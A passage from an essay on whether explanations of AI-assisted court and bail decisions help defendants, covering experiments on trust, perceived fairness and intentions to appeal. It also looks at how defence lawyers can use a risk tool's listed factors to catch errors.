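A tool's reasons might help the defendant even if they do nothing for the judge. He may find a mistake that gives him grounds for appeal. The court also shows him respect by letting him see and answer the case against him, and he may find it easier to accept a ruling he dislikes. Metikoš and van Domselaar separate the first two benefits. Being able to contest a decision helps correct errors, but it also respects a litigant's dignity when there is no error to find. Acceptance is different from both because people can accept a ruling that is wrong.

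There is little evidence on any of these benefits. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in the justice system, found that evaluators often measure efficiency and task performance but give much less attention to fairness, comprehension and procedural legitimacy. The main exceptions are experiments in which members of the public react to an imaginary decision, and these deal mostly with acceptance.

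### Accepting an unfavourable decision

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. The averages below are on seven-point scales and come from *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a UCD Smurfit School press release about the 2026 study. The full paper is available on request.

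| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable (cognitive trust) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process (affective trust) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached this recommendation) |

These are large changes for a few sentences of text. But if 4 is the neutral point, the average participant still leaned towards an appeal after reading an explanation.

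The two figures for appeals are surprisingly close. Explaining how the AI works produced 0.80 of a point of the fall, compared with 0.93 for explaining the particular recommendation, even though the general explanation gives a litigant little information about whether the ruling in his own case is right. Most of the effect therefore probably didn't come from participants learning that their own ruling was sound.

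A larger German experiment varied the reasons more finely. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 people to rate the fairness of decisions by public authorities about moving a refugee, allocating a daycare place and admitting a student. In the daycare case, a mother receives a letter refusing her a place in a bilingual centre. Some participants read only the refusal. Others also read either an empty reason, that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations", or the general rule for allocating places. The fullest letters gave the rule and applied it to her, stating either that her chosen centres had no places or that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

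The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the fairness rating, on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave none. Half of the participants read that an automated system had made the decision, and the other half saw an official's signature.

| Reason in the letter | Official decided | System decided |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
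| Rule, and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Rule, and why this application failed | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Individual reasons raised fairness ratings the most, especially for automated decisions. Without reasons, participants rated the system almost 0.6 points less fair than the official, and individual reasons reduced that gap to about 0.2. But the empty reason raised ratings nearly half as much as individual reasons did for the official, and about a quarter as much for the system.

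Participants rated counterfactual reasons about as fair as ordinary ones, but the eight judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study did not find them useful. The daycare letter had the advantage of identifying something the mother could do next time, whereas a defendant cannot change his age or undo a missed hearing. Henning and Langenbach also chose decisions with clear criteria and leave open whether the results would hold when the decision-maker has discretion, as judges do in bail and sentencing.

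People may respond even to the promise of an explanation. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) had 5,086 Americans read about a defendant caught with four pounds of marijuana in his car. Either a judge or an algorithm refused him bail. Some participants read that the reasoning followed a flowchart that he or anyone else could retrace, and others that it was too complex to describe simply. Nobody saw the flowchart, but mentioning it raised the fairness rating by about 0.3 points out of seven. Giving the defendant a hearing raised it by about as much. Replacing the judge with an algorithm lowered the rating by almost 0.6, so an algorithm with both a hearing and readable reasoning was rated about as fair as a judge who offered neither.

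An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, with 1,710 people, gave similar results and also covered a sentencing decision and a dispute over a camera.

Opinions also depend on which task the machine does. *Algorithms in the court* (Barysė and Sarel, 2023) asked 296 people how much automation would give the fairest result at each stage of a judge's work. Respondents preferred a moderate amount for gathering information and less for analysing it, choosing an outcome and carrying out the decision, which includes writing it up. Those in legal professions wanted even less automation at that last stage. The survey did not test explanations, but it suggests that lawyers might object to a ruling drafted by a language model even if they found nothing wrong with its reasons.

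### Respect and the feeling of respect

The Dublin researchers attribute much of their result to how respected people felt. According to UCD Smurfit School, feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. This figure is weaker evidence than the averages in the table. As Chen and colleagues point out about their own experiments, randomly assigning a treatment shows that it works but not why. To show that respect was the cause, researchers would also have to vary how respected people felt while holding everything else constant.

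In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues examined why participants thought human judges were fairer than algorithms. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained this view better than whether Smith had a voice or whether anyone understood his perspective. Respect may explain why people welcome reasons without explaining why they prefer a human judge.

A defendant can feel respected without being respected. Suppose a court gave every defendant a courteous explanation unrelated to how the tool had scored him. He might well feel that the court had taken him seriously, and his ratings of trust and fairness might rise, but the court would have deceived him. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Chen and colleagues quote, holds that legal procedure treats people as having their own perspective to present. An explanation can help a court treat a defendant this way only if it is true and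 he can respond to it.

Relational theories of procedural justice, which Morin-Martel applies to machine learning in bail decisions, likewise treat a fair procedure as valuable in itself. A court must meet this standard even if fairness ratings are low, and high ratings do not prove that it has. The ratings still matter because research cited by Henning and Langenbach links perceived fairness to compliance with the law. A defendant who thinks his release conditions are fair might therefore be more likely to follow them, though Henning and Langenbach's experiment did not measure compliance.

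The benefits also require different kinds of explanation. A general or even an empty reason can increase acceptance. To find grounds for an appeal, a defendant needs reasons that are specific to his case and accurately reflect how the algorithm reached its recommendation. Treating him with respect also requires accurate reasons, even if he never learns whether they are accurate.

Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people who want to challenge a decision need both a description of how the system works and a justification, meaning reasons why the decision is acceptable. The points table describes how the Montana defendant got his scores of 2 and 3. A justification would also explain why a committee thinks people with those scores should have Level 1 conditions, which his lawyer might want to dispute.

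### Who stops appealing?

A fall in appeals is good if people with hopeless cases save themselves the trouble and expense, but bad if people with good cases give up. The table illustrates this with 1,000 invented rulings, of which 800 are right and 200 wrong. The appeal court corrects 80% of the wrong rulings that reach it and never overturns a right one.

| | Appeals against right rulings | Appeals against wrong rulings | All appeals | Errors corrected |
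|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 240 (30%) | 60 (30%) | 300 | 48 |
| Reasons make everyone more accepting | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 200 | 32 |
| Reasons help people spot errors | 120 (15%) | 80 (40%) | 200 | 64 |

Appeals fall by a third in both of the lower rows, but the appeal court corrects 16 fewer errors than before in one row and 16 more in the other. A court that counted only appeals could not tell these two outcomes apart. Similarly, counting how often a judge agrees with advice does not show whether the judge relies on it appropriately.

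A court might still defend the middle row, where people bring 80 fewer appeals against correct rulings, or five fewer for each error that now goes uncorrected. That trade could be reasonable in a dispute over a camera, but it is much harder to accept when the error keeps someone in jail.

Neither Henning and Langenbach nor Chen and colleagues varied whether the decision was correct, and the Dublin press release mentions no such variation. Chen and colleagues described both the judge and the algorithm as highly accurate, so their participants had little reason to suspect a mistake. These studies therefore cannot show which of the lower rows is closer to the truth. The Dublin result fits the middle row somewhat better, because explaining how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as explaining the particular recommendation.

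*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports two studies of predictive policing software. In both, explanations had no effect on whether participants' trust was appropriate, although one type of explanation increased the trust they reported in the first study. These participants were judging a tool they might use, whereas a defendant has more at stake and knows more about his own case.

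An intention to appeal is also very different from an actual appeal. A defendant with a lawyer will usually ask whether he has grounds, and the lawyer's opinion of the ruling may matter more than his trust in the AI. Researchers could test whether explanations help people spot errors by planting a factual error in half of the rulings and telling participants the true facts. If explanations do help, participants who see them should be more likely to appeal against the faulty rulings and less likely to appeal against the others.

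### An explanation in the defence lawyer's hands

Defence lawyers have a stronger motive than judges to look for errors that hurt their clients, and they can ask a client about each line of a report. Suppose the Montana defendant's report had wrongly listed a dropped charge as pending, which would have moved him from Level 1 to Level 2. He could tell his lawyer, who could find the record of the dismissal, work out the correct scores from the public points table and give the judge a half-page calculation.

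The difference is clearer under the earlier rule about checking, which compares *q* × *d* × *L* with *c*, the effort of checking. For the lawyer, *d* (the chance that a check would reveal the error) is higher and *c* is lower. The defendant who missed two hearings because he was in hospital can serve as an example, with invented figures.

| Who checks | *q* | *d* | *L* | *q* × *d* × *L* | *c* | Worth checking? |
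|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, from the court file | 0.1 | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Lawyer, by asking her client | 0.1 | 0.9 | 100 | 9 | 1 | Yes |

A tool might list a defendant's two missed hearings among the reasons for its recommendation. The judge is unlikely to learn anything from the court file, which confirms that he missed both. A judge alone would find it hard to catch this kind of "plausible but wrong" recommendation, but the list of factors helps by prompting the defendant's lawyer to ask why he was absent. She can't verify the forecast any better than the judge can, but she can supply facts that the tool left out.

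Glenn Rodríguez's parole case supports part of this argument, since he found the mistake on his COMPAS form himself. An explanation would have helped him most if he had received it before the hearing and it had included the weights, which he needed to show that the mistake mattered.

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) extends the point to language models, arguing that if a court uses an AI's output to support a ruling, the parties must be able to examine and challenge the process behind it. If a judge disclosed a model's draft before she ruled, the lawyer for the side it went against would have strong reason to search for any precedent the model had missed.

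But a defence lawyer will not volunteer errors that favour her client. In the California case of the mistyped criminal history, the defendant's lawyer had no motive to point out the mistake, while a prosecutor with the same report would have had one. Idaho's law opens the calculations to both sides, so each can check for errors that hurt its case.

The argument also assumes that the lawyer has time, but she may have met her client minutes before a bail hearing. She may also know less about statistics than the tool's supplier. None of the experiments on explanations described so far tested defence lawyers, so their advantage over judges remains plausible but unproven. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* also raises the problem that parties who understand AI may gain an unfair advantage over those who don't.

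*JudgmentLens* (2026), a study of how litigants make sense of court judgments, found that understanding a judgment did not readily lead people to the next procedural step. Participants cared more about how the court had weighed their evidence and claims than about the definitions of legal terms. Likewise, a defendant without a lawyer could learn from a clear account of his risk score why he was in jail but not what he could do about it.

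*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to write individual explanations of refusals by government agencies, including what evidence a person would need to succeed on appeal. In a bail case, such an explanation might tell the defendant that two missed hearings had raised his score and that he should bring proof if he had been in hospital. Explanations like this might well increase appeals. A court that judged explanations by how many people accepted its rulings would count the increase as a failure, even if the extra appeals deserved to succeed.
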